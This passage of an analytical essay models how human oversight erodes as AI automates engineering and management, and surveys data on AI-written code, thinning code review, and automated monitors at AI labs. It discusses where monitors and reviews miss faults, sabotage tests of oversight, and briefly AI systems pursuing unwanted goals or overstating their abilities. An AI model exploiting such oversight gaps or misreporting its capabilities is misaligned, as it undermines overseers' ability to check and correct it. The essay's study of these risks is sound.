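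They expect automated research to produce fewer results that people can read and to leave people less time to read them. Some participants worried that a system with unwanted goals could pursue them through the research process. A mistake in how an AI company trains its next assistant could affect every company that uses it, whereas a mistake in the cement company's scheduling program affects only that company and its customers. If companies all use the same assistant to review code, they may all miss the same faults.

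AI research alone doesn't produce cement, but Critch's 2022 concept of a "fully general tech company" helps connect the two. He defined it as a company that could become a world leader in almost any industry with about a year's effort, if its board and chief executive chose to. He called the moment a company gains this ability a "tech company singularity", and in April 2022 he predicted that it would happen between 2027 and 2033.

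The definition of a fully general company concerns what the company can do, using its staff and money as well as its AI. A company that could take over the cement industry but holds back to avoid trouble with regulators still qualifies. Such a company might exist before any AI system can match people at everything. The definition is loose, since a rich enough company could buy its way into some industries, but it identifies an important shortcut. A fully general company could compete with cement makers directly instead of waiting for them to adopt its software.

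| Step in the engineering-first story | If ordinary companies automate their engineering | If AI companies automate their own research |
|---|---|---|
| The coding assistant spreads to most industries | Shorter, because the assistant helps each company fit it to its own systems | Shorter if better assistants need less fitting, and a fully general company could skip this step by entering industries itself |
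| Companies build negotiating software | Much shorter, because custom software becomes cheap | Little direct effect, though better models would negotiate better |
| Companies and factories form a production web | Somewhat shorter, though factories still take time to build | Little effect until the new systems are good at industrial work |
| The manager-assistant appears | Little effect, because most companies wait for a developer to offer one | Potentially much shorter, because AI does the research needed to build it |

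Critch saw the tech company singularity partly as an opportunity. He hoped that scientists, regulators, investors and the public could press companies to build useful, controllable tools instead of autonomous agents. His definition leaves the decision to enter an industry with the board and the chief executive. But if they rely on plans and forecasts from software that nobody in the company can check, they have the same problem as the head of logistics.

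The workshop participants also disagreed about whether AI that excels at AI research would do well in other fields. It might learn a new field from very little data, or it might need large amounts of data about cement plants and many rounds of trial and error. In the second case, large effects on other industries would lag behind the automation of AI companies. Toner and colleagues note that this lag could give governments time to respond. They also warn that rapid progress could stay hidden inside the companies until they used the new systems outside.

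### How automation can make oversight easier

Human engineers can be hard to supervise too. They forget why they made a choice, or leave the company without writing it down, whereas AI agents produce detailed logs. Chan and colleagues add that a company can monitor agents continuously, which would be impractical and socially unacceptable with people. Other AI systems could search the records for problems, perhaps better or more cheaply than human reviewers. Agents may also eventually make fewer mistakes than people, and so need less oversight.

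Chan and colleagues compare this to the switch from machine instructions to modern programming languages. Programmers gave up control over many details, but they can now write much more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intended. Perhaps a manager who doesn't understand his company's code is no worse off than a programmer who doesn't read machine instructions.

The comparison with a compiler holds only in part. A compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions, follows fixed rules, whereas a request to "schedule the deliveries" leaves much open, including what to do about maintenance. Managers can safely ignore the details only if their instructions specify everything important or someone checks what the instructions left out.

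Records help with such checks only if they are complete, the agents can't alter them and the company keeps them. In Lopopolo's project, each test copy of the product has its own logs, which the system deletes once the agent finishes its task. Temporary logs are fine for fixing bugs, but an investigator who wanted to know a year later why the lorries broke down would need a permanent record. People must also be able to follow the record. Bainbridge argued that if a person has to check a computer's decisions, the computer must make them by a method and at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

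The checks also have to be independent of the software that does the work. StrongDM takes a step in this direction by storing scenarios outside the codebase. A company could go further by using another developer's model as the judge and by having people write some of the scenarios without help. A mechanic at the cement company, for example, would probably have mentioned brakes if asked to describe a good delivery schedule.

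Freeing people to review helps only if their reviewing time grows faster than the amount of work to review. Suppose an engineer used to spend ten hours a week reviewing five changes, or two hours on each. Automation frees her to review for 40 hours a week, but she now receives 50 changes, which leaves 48 minutes for each. She would have more time per change than before only if she received fewer than 20. Choosing carefully which changes to review can help. *Harness Engineering*, a response to Lopopolo's article with almost the same title, argues that good tooling should direct human input to where it matters most and need not eliminate it. The engineer could spend a day on a change that affects brakes and skip one that alters the colour of a button, provided that she decides which changes are important, rather than the agent.

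She also has to stay good at her job. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, since their operators step in least often. Software engineers could likewise build some parts by hand and look for faults a colleague has planted.

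A company can measure whether its oversight works. Chan and colleagues propose telling an AI system to sabotage research in a safe copy of the company's systems and counting how often the company's checks catch it. They also suggest comparing how many defects later turn up in work that received more or less review. If closely reviewed work has as many defects as lightly reviewed work of the same kind and difficulty, the reviewers are probably approving things they don't understand.

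Like check-ins, these measures take time and money, and a rival that skips them will seem better run until its lorries start to break down.

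## How fast oversight is lost in each order

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch argues that competition leads to the same result whichever kind of job software takes over first. That still leaves room for people to lose oversight sooner on one route than on the other. A simple model can show how. It uses coverage, the share of decisions or changes that a person has checked:

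coverage = review hours available ÷ (number of decisions × hours per check)

Coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent. It is a cruder measure than oversight, because a reviewer can read something without understanding it, but falling coverage is one way an oversight gap can open.

In this made-up example, a firm makes 1,000 technical changes a week. Each takes half an hour to check, and the firm has 500 hours a week to check them. It also makes 100 management decisions a week. Each takes two hours to check, and the firm has 200 hours a week for that. People can therefore check everything at the start. Then software takes over one function and doubles its output every six months, while the review hours stay the same. At month 12, software takes over the other function too, and that output also starts to double.

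### Why management has a brake

On the engineering-first route, the firm makes 2,000 technical changes a week by month 6 and 4,000 by month 12. Coverage falls to 50 per cent and then to 25 per cent.

The management-first route starts more slowly because human staff still have to carry out the software's decisions. Suppose they used to carry out 100 a week and can handle at most 150. The software reaches that limit after three and a half months. By month 12 it could make 400 decisions a week, but the staff still act on only 150. The managers have time to check 100 of those, so coverage stays at 67 per cent.

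| Month | Engineering first: technical coverage | Engineering first: management coverage | Management first: technical coverage | Management first: management coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 12, before the second takeover | 25% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 12, after the second takeover | 25% | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| 18 | 13% | 50% | 50% | 13% |
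| 24 | 6% | 25% | 25% | 6% |

The limit of 150 no longer applies once software takes over engineering, and management coverage drops from 67 to 25 per cent at once. This drop is probably too abrupt, because the calculation assumes that the new engineering software can immediately carry out everything the management software decides. If the limit instead doubled every six months from then on, management coverage would fall to 33 per cent at month 18 and 17 per cent at month 24.

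In the basic version, the two routes end as mirror images. The brake delays the loss of oversight by most of a year but does not prevent it.

Much depends on when the second takeover happens, and month 12 is an arbitrary choice. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a firm that replaces a person once AI costs less, including the cost of risks such as errors and regulatory breaches. The cost of training an AI system is spread over everyone who uses it, so AI gets cheaper for each firm as more firms adopt it, even if it gets no better. Adoption by other firms could therefore bring forward a firm's second takeover. Banerjee and Singh also find that replacement can be sudden, with little change until AI becomes cheaper than people and a great deal afterwards.

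### Could managers hold engineering back?

Nothing in the model slows engineering, but managers could slow it by accepting only work that they understand. Suppose they can follow the purpose and main risks of 1,500 changes a week and turn down the rest. Technical coverage would then stay at 67 per cent until month 12, when the manager-assistant would start accepting everything and coverage would drop to 25 per cent. Management coverage follows exactly the same path on the management-first route, so both routes would lose oversight at the same speed.

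A stricter firm could release only changes that someone has checked. Coverage would stay at 100 per cent, but the firm would still release only 1,000 changes a week. Bhati (2026) likewise argues in *Beyond Code Generation* that having people read every line limits the agents' output to what the reviewers can handle.

These brakes depend on people choosing to keep them, unlike the one on management. If staff can carry out only 150 decisions, that limit holds even if the whole board wants to go faster. But managers could drop a rule that they must understand what they accept, and they would be under the same pressure to do so as boards are to drop their check-ins.

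Still, something does seem to be slowing engineering at present. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. According to Bhati's summary, autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 180 per cent, but projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large marketplaces but no increase in total use.

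They attribute this to human bottlenecks between writing software and releasing it, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which is low and means that one can't easily replace the other. If the two start out with equal weight in a standard production formula, even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent while human effort stays the same.

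If the firm's changes grew by 180 per cent, as commits did, its technical coverage would fall to 36 per cent. If they grew by 30 per cent, as releases did, it would fall to 77 per cent. The 77 per cent figure overstates coverage, because a release can bundle many changes. It is also unclear how much of the bottleneck is people checking the work. Some of it may be people deciding what to build or finding customers, which slows a firm down without adding oversight.

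*AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) suggests another limit. It predicts that each supervisor will at first handle more subordinates as AI takes over routine work. But the number stops growing if each subordinate still needs a fixed amount of the supervisor's time for decisions. For example, if each needs two hours a week, a supervisor with 40 hours can handle at most 20. The limit disappears if the supervisor approves their proposals without reading them.

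### Faster checks and faster software

Suppose AI assistance cuts the time for a technical check from 30 minutes to six. The engineering-first firm can then check 5,000 changes a week, so its coverage stays at 100 per cent until about month 14 and is still 31 per cent at month 24. Each halving of the time per check delays the loss of coverage by six months. To keep coverage steady, the firm would have to halve the time every six months, which would reduce a 30-minute check to less than two minutes after two years.

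A more promising approach is for people to read a formal specification instead of the code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) proposes that a coding agent write a mathematical proof that its code meets a specification of about 25 lines, and that a small, trusted program check the proof. The amount of reading would then grow with the number of things the firm wants from its software, not with the amount of code or how often an agent rewrites it. But someone still has to notice if the specification leaves out something important. The method is also of little use for a decision to enter a new market, since nobody can write down in advance what would prove the decision right.

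Ordinary tests may save less time than they seem to. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) notes that developers rarely write tests before they ask AI for code. The AI writes the tests along with the code, which does not always make checking easier.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that firms should give up human review altogether. The faster agents write code, the longer the review queue grows, until reviewers under time pressure treat review as a formality. This fairly describes the engineering-first route when nothing holds engineering back. But the paper's remedy, having agents review the code, takes human coverage to zero on the first day. Whether that is safe depends largely on whether the reviewing agents make different mistakes from the agents that write the code.

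The speed of the software matters too:

| Software doubles its output every | Engineering first: technical coverage at month 12 | Management first: management coverage just before the second takeover | Management first: management coverage just after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 67% | 6% |
| 6 months | 25% | 67% | 25% |
| 12 months | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| 24 months | 71% | 71% | 71% |

If output doubles only every two years, the staff can keep up with the management software for the whole first year and the order makes no difference. If it doubles every three months, the order matters a lot before month 12, and the management-first firm then loses nearly all its coverage in one step.

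### Checking by sample

Few firms would try to check everything. If one technical change in 100 is faulty and reviewers check 1,000 changes a week at random, they will find about ten faulty ones and can estimate the fault rate to within roughly 0.6 percentage points. This is true whether the firm makes 4,000 changes a week or 16,000, so the firm can still use sampling to measure how good its software is long after reviewers have begun to check only a small share of changes.

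Spot checks work less well for management. With 200 hours a week, managers can check only 100 decisions. If one decision in 100 is faulty, they will find no faults in 37 per cent of weeks, and they would take months to notice if that rate doubled.

Reviewers who check only a sample of changes also miss most of the faults. At month 24, the engineering-first firm makes 160 faulty changes a week, and its reviewers catch 10 of them.

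The firm can do better by checking the riskiest work first, as Bhati and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommend. If one change in ten is risky and the firm can tell which, it can check every risky change until about month 20. But if the sorting misses one risky change in ten, the firm will be releasing 80 risky changes unread every week by month 18.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns that a person in the process may provide little oversight, because they may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. In all these cases the work would still count as checked under coverage, so real oversight could be well below the figures in the tables.

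### Why some work is expensive to check

The model takes the time per check as given. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, try to explain what makes checking expensive. In the simple version of their model, they arrange all tasks in order from the easiest to automate (*i* = 0) to the hardest (*i* = 1). Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = *i* ÷ *K*

cost to verify = *w* × *t* ÷ *S*

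*K* is computing power combined with recorded knowledge, *w* is the wage of the expert who checks the work, *S* is that expert's experience, and *t* is the time it takes for the quality of the work to become clear. Catalini and colleagues contrast a compiler error, which shows up in milliseconds, with a venture capital investment, which may take years to prove good or bad. They treat this delay as a cost because someone is responsible for the outcome the whole time.

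A firm automates a task once automating it costs less than the wage, and it can afford to verify the work if verification costs less than the firm has budgeted for it. As *K* grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero for every task. Nothing similar lowers the cost to verify, which rises if experts lose their experience or their wages grow faster than their skill. More tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, and Catalini and colleagues call this region the "runaway risk zone".

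On this argument, the management-first route is more dangerous at the start. If wages and experience are equal, a decision that takes a year to prove right or wrong costs 52 times as much to verify as one that takes a week. Much engineering work gives quick feedback, so a firm that automates it first can still afford to check much of it. A firm that automates strategy first immediately enters the risk zone. The coverage model does not capture this difference because it counts a management decision as checked after two hours. That is enough time for a manager to check the reasoning behind a new factory, but not to find out whether the factory will be profitable.

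The argument is weaker if the cost of verifying does not grow in proportion to the delay. A competent manager can often spot a bad plan long before it fails. Some engineering faults stay hidden for years, and Catalini and colleagues themselves give the example of code that passes every test but contains a vulnerability deep in its dependencies. The model also has no departments and takes wages, budgets and the growth of computing power as given. It therefore does not predict whether engineering or management is automated first, only that tasks with low automation costs are automated before those with high ones, wherever they are in the firm.

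Even when a firm knows the danger, it may deploy work that it cannot verify. This makes sense for the firm if checking would cost more than its own share of the damage from a failure, since other people bear the rest. A firm can also have AI check the work, which gets cheaper as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues attach a large penalty to this because the AI that checks the work may share blind spots with the AI that produced it. They assume the penalty and do not measure it, so their model cannot settle the dispute with *The End of Code Review*.

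They also treat alignment as something that needs maintenance. People's corrections raise it, and it drifts down as AI does more work that people cannot verify. If both pressures are constant, alignment settles at

correction ÷ (correction + drift)

on a scale from 0 to 1. When correction is three times as strong as drift, alignment settles at 0.75. If a board then cuts its check-ins so that correction falls by two-thirds, it settles at 0.5. On the management-first route, fewer check-ins would thus do lasting damage even if the board never gave them up completely.

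### AI as worker or as problem-solver

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, model where in a firm AI is useful. In their model, each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1, which is the share of problems that he or she can solve. Workers take on problems and pass the ones they cannot solve to a more knowledgeable "solver". Each request takes up a fraction *h* of the solver's time, so one solver can support

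*n* = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers with knowledge *z*. AI has a single level of knowledge, and there is enough computing power for firms to run as many copies as they can use.

A firm can use AI as its workers and keep a human solver, which resembles the engineering-first route. Or it can keep human workers and use AI as the solver, which resembles the management-first route, although a solver helps workers rather than giving them orders.

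In one of Ide and Talamàs's examples, *h* = 0.5 and the AI can solve 85 per cent of problems, so a human solver can support about 13 AI workers. If she can solve 95 per cent of problems, the firm produces 12.7 units of output per person. In a firm with an AI solver, each human worker takes on one problem at a time and solves it 85 per cent of the time with the AI's help, so the firm produces 0.85 units per person. AI multiplies what a person can produce only when it does the work itself. This supports the brake in the coverage model, which also arises because people have to do the work.

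The model is less informative about oversight. The human solver receives only the 15 per cent of problems that AI workers cannot solve. She has no need to check the rest, because in the model everyone knows how capable the AI is and it never produces a wrong answer that looks right. If it did, she could not find out, because nobody would bring her the problem.

Ide and Talamàs also find that total output is higher when AI can work alone than when it may only advise. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce output, and a country or firm that adopted it would have a reason to give it up. In their model, AI with the knowledge of a typical worker always does some of the workers' jobs, and only more knowledgeable AI is certain to be used as a solver. If AI improves gradually, it would then tend to enter firms in workers' jobs first.

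Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, account for AI answers that look right but are wrong. They assume that mistakes are so costly that the firm has people check everything the AI does. When AI does the workers' tasks, the firm hires fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because those who remain must be able to check its output. When AI answers the workers' questions in place of senior experts, the experts check its advice and the firm can hire workers who know less.

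This gives the engineering-first firm a reason to keep people who can spot a fault. The management-first firm ends up with less knowledgeable staff, although it depends on them to notice when the software's instructions make no sense. However, both results depend on people checking everything, which takes time. If a check takes half as long as the work, AI can at most double each worker's output, even if it never makes a mistake. A firm that stopped checking would avoid this limit, but it would also lose its reason to hire people who know enough to check.

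### Who notices, and when

On the engineering-first route, the loss of oversight is visible almost immediately in the number of unread changes. After one month the firm makes about 1,120 technical changes a week, and 120 of them go unread. Reviewers notice first because their queue is growing. Managers may take much longer to notice, since projects arrive faster than before and nothing has obviously gone wrong. They find out if a reviewer tells them or something fails.

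The management-first route is more misleading. Management coverage falls to 67 per cent in less than four months and then stays there for more than eight. A board could easily conclude that the situation was stable, just before coverage fell to 25 per cent. Bad strategy can take years to show in the results, so the board might not yet know how the first automated decisions had turned out.

By month 12 the software could make 250 more decisions a week than the staff can carry out. The staff notice this first, because they get more instructions than they can follow. If they complain, the board may misread this warning sign, decide that the company needs faster engineers, and so remove the limit on speed that was protecting it.

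### How hard the loss is to reverse

Suppose the firm stops all new work and uses its review hours to read everything that nobody has checked. The table shows how long this would take, depending on which function the firm automated first.

| | Unchecked after 12 months | Time to catch up | Unchecked after 24 months | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering first (technical changes) | about 60,500 | 61 weeks | about 459,000 | 8.8 years |
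| Management first (management decisions) | about 2,200 | 22 weeks | about 42,000 | 8.1 years |

The management-first firm is in a much better position after one year, but the difference is small after two. The real backlogs would be shorter, because later changes replace earlier ones and many decisions stop mattering. Still, a firm with competitors would find it hard to stop all new work for even a few weeks.

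After reading the backlog, the firm also has to undo the mistakes it finds. This is usually easier on the engineering-first route, since restoring an old version of a program is simpler than buying back a factory.

Lost skills may be harder to recover than lost time. In the model of Catalini and colleagues, experience grows through hands-on work or realistic simulated practice and otherwise fades at a constant rate. If it faded by 10 per cent a year, a group that did neither would lose half its experience in about seven years, and the cost of verifying work would double. Automation also removes the junior jobs where people used to gain experience, so a firm that waits too long may find no experienced people to hire.

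Catalini and colleagues point out that fields differ in how much people can learn from study alone. Theoretical physics is at one extreme and entrepreneurship, which people learn mainly by doing, is near the other. Management is probably closer to entrepreneurship, so good managers would be hard to replace once a generation had gone without practice. But until month 12 the management-first firm still employs engineers and other staff who know how the company works, and the board could promote some of them. The engineering-first firm still has its managers, but they can't read the code. It would have to find engineers elsewhere, perhaps after other firms had also stopped training them.

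## What has happened to oversight in software engineering and AI research

The coverage model assumed that software doubles its output every six months while people's reviewing hours stay the same. Output at the companies that build AI has grown at close to that rate. A typical engineer at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat until the end of 2024, so nearly all of the increase came in about 17 months, a doubling every five or six months. It is harder to find out what people have done about checking this code, because companies publish much more about output than about review.

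### How much code AI writes

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar figures of 75 per cent of new code at Google, from a 2026 speech by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and 80 per cent at OpenAI, from an interview with its president, Greg Brockman.

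These percentages measure slightly different things. Anthropic counts lines that reach production, though its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more by also counting scripts and experimental code. Pichai's figure is for code that AI generates and engineers approve, so it includes a human check, at least nominally. None of the companies says what share of the code a person has read.

Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates its engineers' productivity gains. But quantity is what matters for oversight, because a reviewer has to read each line whether or not it was worth writing. Even if engineers who no longer write code spend four times as long reviewing it, they have only half as long for each line when there is eight times as much code.

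The company says that human review has become a new bottleneck. This is mildly reassuring because it implies that people still review the work, but the delay also gives the company a reason to review less.

### How much of the research AI does

Writing code is only part of developing AI. Someone also has to choose the experiments, keep the training runs going and decide which results to believe. To track how much of this work AI does, the research group Epoch AI listed more than 60 tasks and rated each on a scale from 0 to 5. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) calls the ratings quite subjective and invites corrections, but the scale itself has proved useful:

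| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 (marginal) | Helps now and then, for example by looking things up | Work much as before |
| 2 (assists) | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3 (collaborates) | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| 4 (leads) | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
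| 5 (autonomous) | Completes the whole task | Little or nothing |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for oversight because a person goes from making the decisions to approving the result, and people can approve a result without understanding it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of the measured work autonomously. The share that Claude led had been under 1 per cent in February, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If both figures are right, people went from making the decisions to approving them in about a quarter of the work within six months.

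Anthropic gathered about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of it AI did. If Claude overestimates AI's contribution, the ratings will be too high. It is less clear why that bias would have grown so much since February, so the rise in the ratings is probably more reliable than their level.

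OpenAI reports similar measurements in *Research Acceleration: The View Inside OpenAI* (2026), including how often its agents succeed at tasks of different lengths and how often people have to step in. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither company has said what level of these measurements would lead it to limit the work.

Claude gets its best results when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic regularly asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times faster, and by April 2026 Claude was making it run about 52 times faster. In another experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed about 23 per cent in a week. The agents designed every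 experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Choosing a direction is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone off on a detour and had Claude suggest a next step based only on the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, rated this suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it did so only about 20 per cent of the time.

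In outside tests too, AI models' judgement lags behind their engineering. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked leading models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's answer to its title is "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise". *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, whose authors then graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without help but fell short on the research.

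Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent in October 2026. All these tests are small, and newer models may soon outdate their results.

### How much faster the research goes

A company can hand much of its work to AI without getting much faster if people remain the bottleneck. To see whether that was happening at Anthropic, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks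 are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times faster, and brought their forecasts forward. They now all think it likely that in 2027 a company will be better off with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. That is a lot to conclude from one estimate with such a wide range. But even if the true figure is 1.4, people have less time to understand each generation of models before the next one arrives.

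Outsiders cannot check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Competition between AI companies thus limits what the public can know about them, as well as how much time their own staff have for checking.

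### What has happened to code review

The best data on code review come from open-source projects, where anyone can see who commented on what. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. They analysed pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that someone else can review before they become part of the project. There were between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

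By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of pull requests showed traces of AI. The true share must be higher, since many tools leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024.

The share of pull requests that got a human review hardly changed, so by this measure alone oversight is healthy. The share stayed at about 80 per cent for pull requests without traces of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces, but this difference disappears if projects with more contributors get more weight instead of those with more pull requests.

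Reviews became much thinner. In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments for every thousand lines of code. By June 2026, that rate had fallen by 54 per cent on pull requests without traces of AI and by 64 per cent on those with them.

The growth in code may explain why comments per line fell. If reviewers had written the same number of comments while the amount of code grew 2.8 times, comments per line would have fallen to about 35 per cent of their old level. They actually fell to 36 per cent for AI code and 46 per cent for other code. The measurements of code growth and comment rates cover somewhat different groups of people, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, reviewers seem to be making about the same effort as before and spreading it over nearly three times as much code, much as the coverage model assumed.

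The decline may have a more innocent explanation. Software may now catch the small mistakes that used to fill review comments, or AI may write more of the long, repetitive files that need little discussion. Reviewers may also be reading carefully and finding less to object to. Bodkin and colleagues say only that the decline is "suggestive of reduced attention".

The decline in human review is steepest among what they call fleet operators, accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. There were only 42 of them, but their share of merged pull requests rose from 4.7 to 15.2 per cent. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and fewer than 30 per cent in the spring of 2026. Among projects that were active throughout, the fall was smaller, to about 40 per cent. Bodkin and colleagues did not check how much of this work came from AI.

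AI companies may review code more or less closely than open-source projects do. They can order their staff to review it, and they have more at stake if a fault gets through. But they also have the best agents and the strongest reasons to hurry, which could lead them to review less.

### Software that checks software

At Anthropic, an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can enter the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Human engineers, whom Anthropic considers among the best in the world at building such systems, had let all of those bugs through.

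This is the strongest evidence so far that automated review can improve on what people did. But the test used only bugs that people had missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people caught the software would have missed. The result therefore supports adding an automated reviewer to human ones much more than it supports replacing them. The software also missed two-thirds of the bugs, and most of them were probably in code that people had written. Claude may score lower when it reviews code that Claude wrote, because of shared blind spots.

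Even so, many AI researchers seem to be replacing human checks with AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI, and increasingly use it to write the tests and check the code.

Anthropic also monitors its agents. One system checks each action before the agent takes it and can block it. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 in total. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. The 50 or so with the highest priority go to a person, IT之家 reports.

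No human workforce has ever been under such constant observation, so in this respect automation has made oversight easier, as Chan and colleagues expected. But people read only 50 of the 100,000 transcripts each week, and software chooses which ones. That may be enough if the software ranks them well. The company could check by having people read a random sample of the rest to see whether they find anything worse. The monitors also look mainly for dangerous actions. An agent can run a badly designed experiment and draw the wrong conclusion without doing anything a monitor would need to block.

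### What engineers still understand

People who let AI do their work may learn less from it, which would make them worse at overseeing the AI even if they had time to do so. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete small tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant scored 50 per cent on average and those without it 67 per cent. The group with the assistant finished the tasks slightly sooner, but the difference could be due to chance.

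Developers who asked the assistant to explain things, or who made sure they understood what it had written, learned about as much as those who worked alone. The experiment was small and provides little evidence about experts. But new engineers will eventually have to supervise these systems, and Bainbridge feared that later generations of operators would lack the skills of the first.

Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people use Claude Code, which by default asks permission before it acts. New users let it act without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, which may be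 better supervision than routinely approving every step, as long as they notice when to interrupt.

Interruptions are an ambiguous sign, though. Anthropic's own staff correct Claude less and less often, even on the hardest tasks, and the company takes this as evidence that the code works. A copy of Claude judged that 76 per cent of sessions on open-ended problems succeeded without corrections in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Either better work or less attentive supervision would produce this pattern. Bodkin and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from such figures whether someone understands the code or just keeps asking for changes until the output looks right.

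Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a personal statement on AI risk that he barely looks at raw code any more, and that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of work that models do. Another OpenAI researcher, known online as roon, wrote that staff have little choice but to ask one copy of the company's Astra model to read what another copy has written. He thought people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

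An employee quoted by Anthropic described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Another missed the small favours colleagues used to ask of each other, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but those favours also created some "mutual awareness". When engineers stop asking each other for help, they also stop finding out what their colleagues are building, and so lose a form of informal oversight that companies didn't have to organise.

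A handful of quotations cannot show how common any of this is, especially when Selsam was writing to warn people and Anthropic chose which of its employees to quote. But they are consistent with "Steps of AI Adoption", a more systematic guide to how organisations hand work over to agents, which Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, published in July 2026. Cherny wrote that Anthropic was at step 3 and pushing towards step 4. At step 3, the development process runs automatically, with automated reviews and controls on what goes into the agents, and people deal only with exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself, hundreds or thousands of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

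Managing by exception works well if the system recognises the exceptions. The system would never have flagged the cement company's skipped maintenance, because every delivery was on time. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither step includes a check that people understand what the agents have built.

Companies have at least one commercial reason to keep people who understand the work. A separate Anthropic study of Claude Code found that success depends on how well users understand the problem, not on whether they trained as programmers. Experts did only modestly better than people with an intermediate grasp of the subject. A company therefore has some reason to employ people who know about cement, but less reason to employ people who can read the scheduling program.

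### Testing whether people understand

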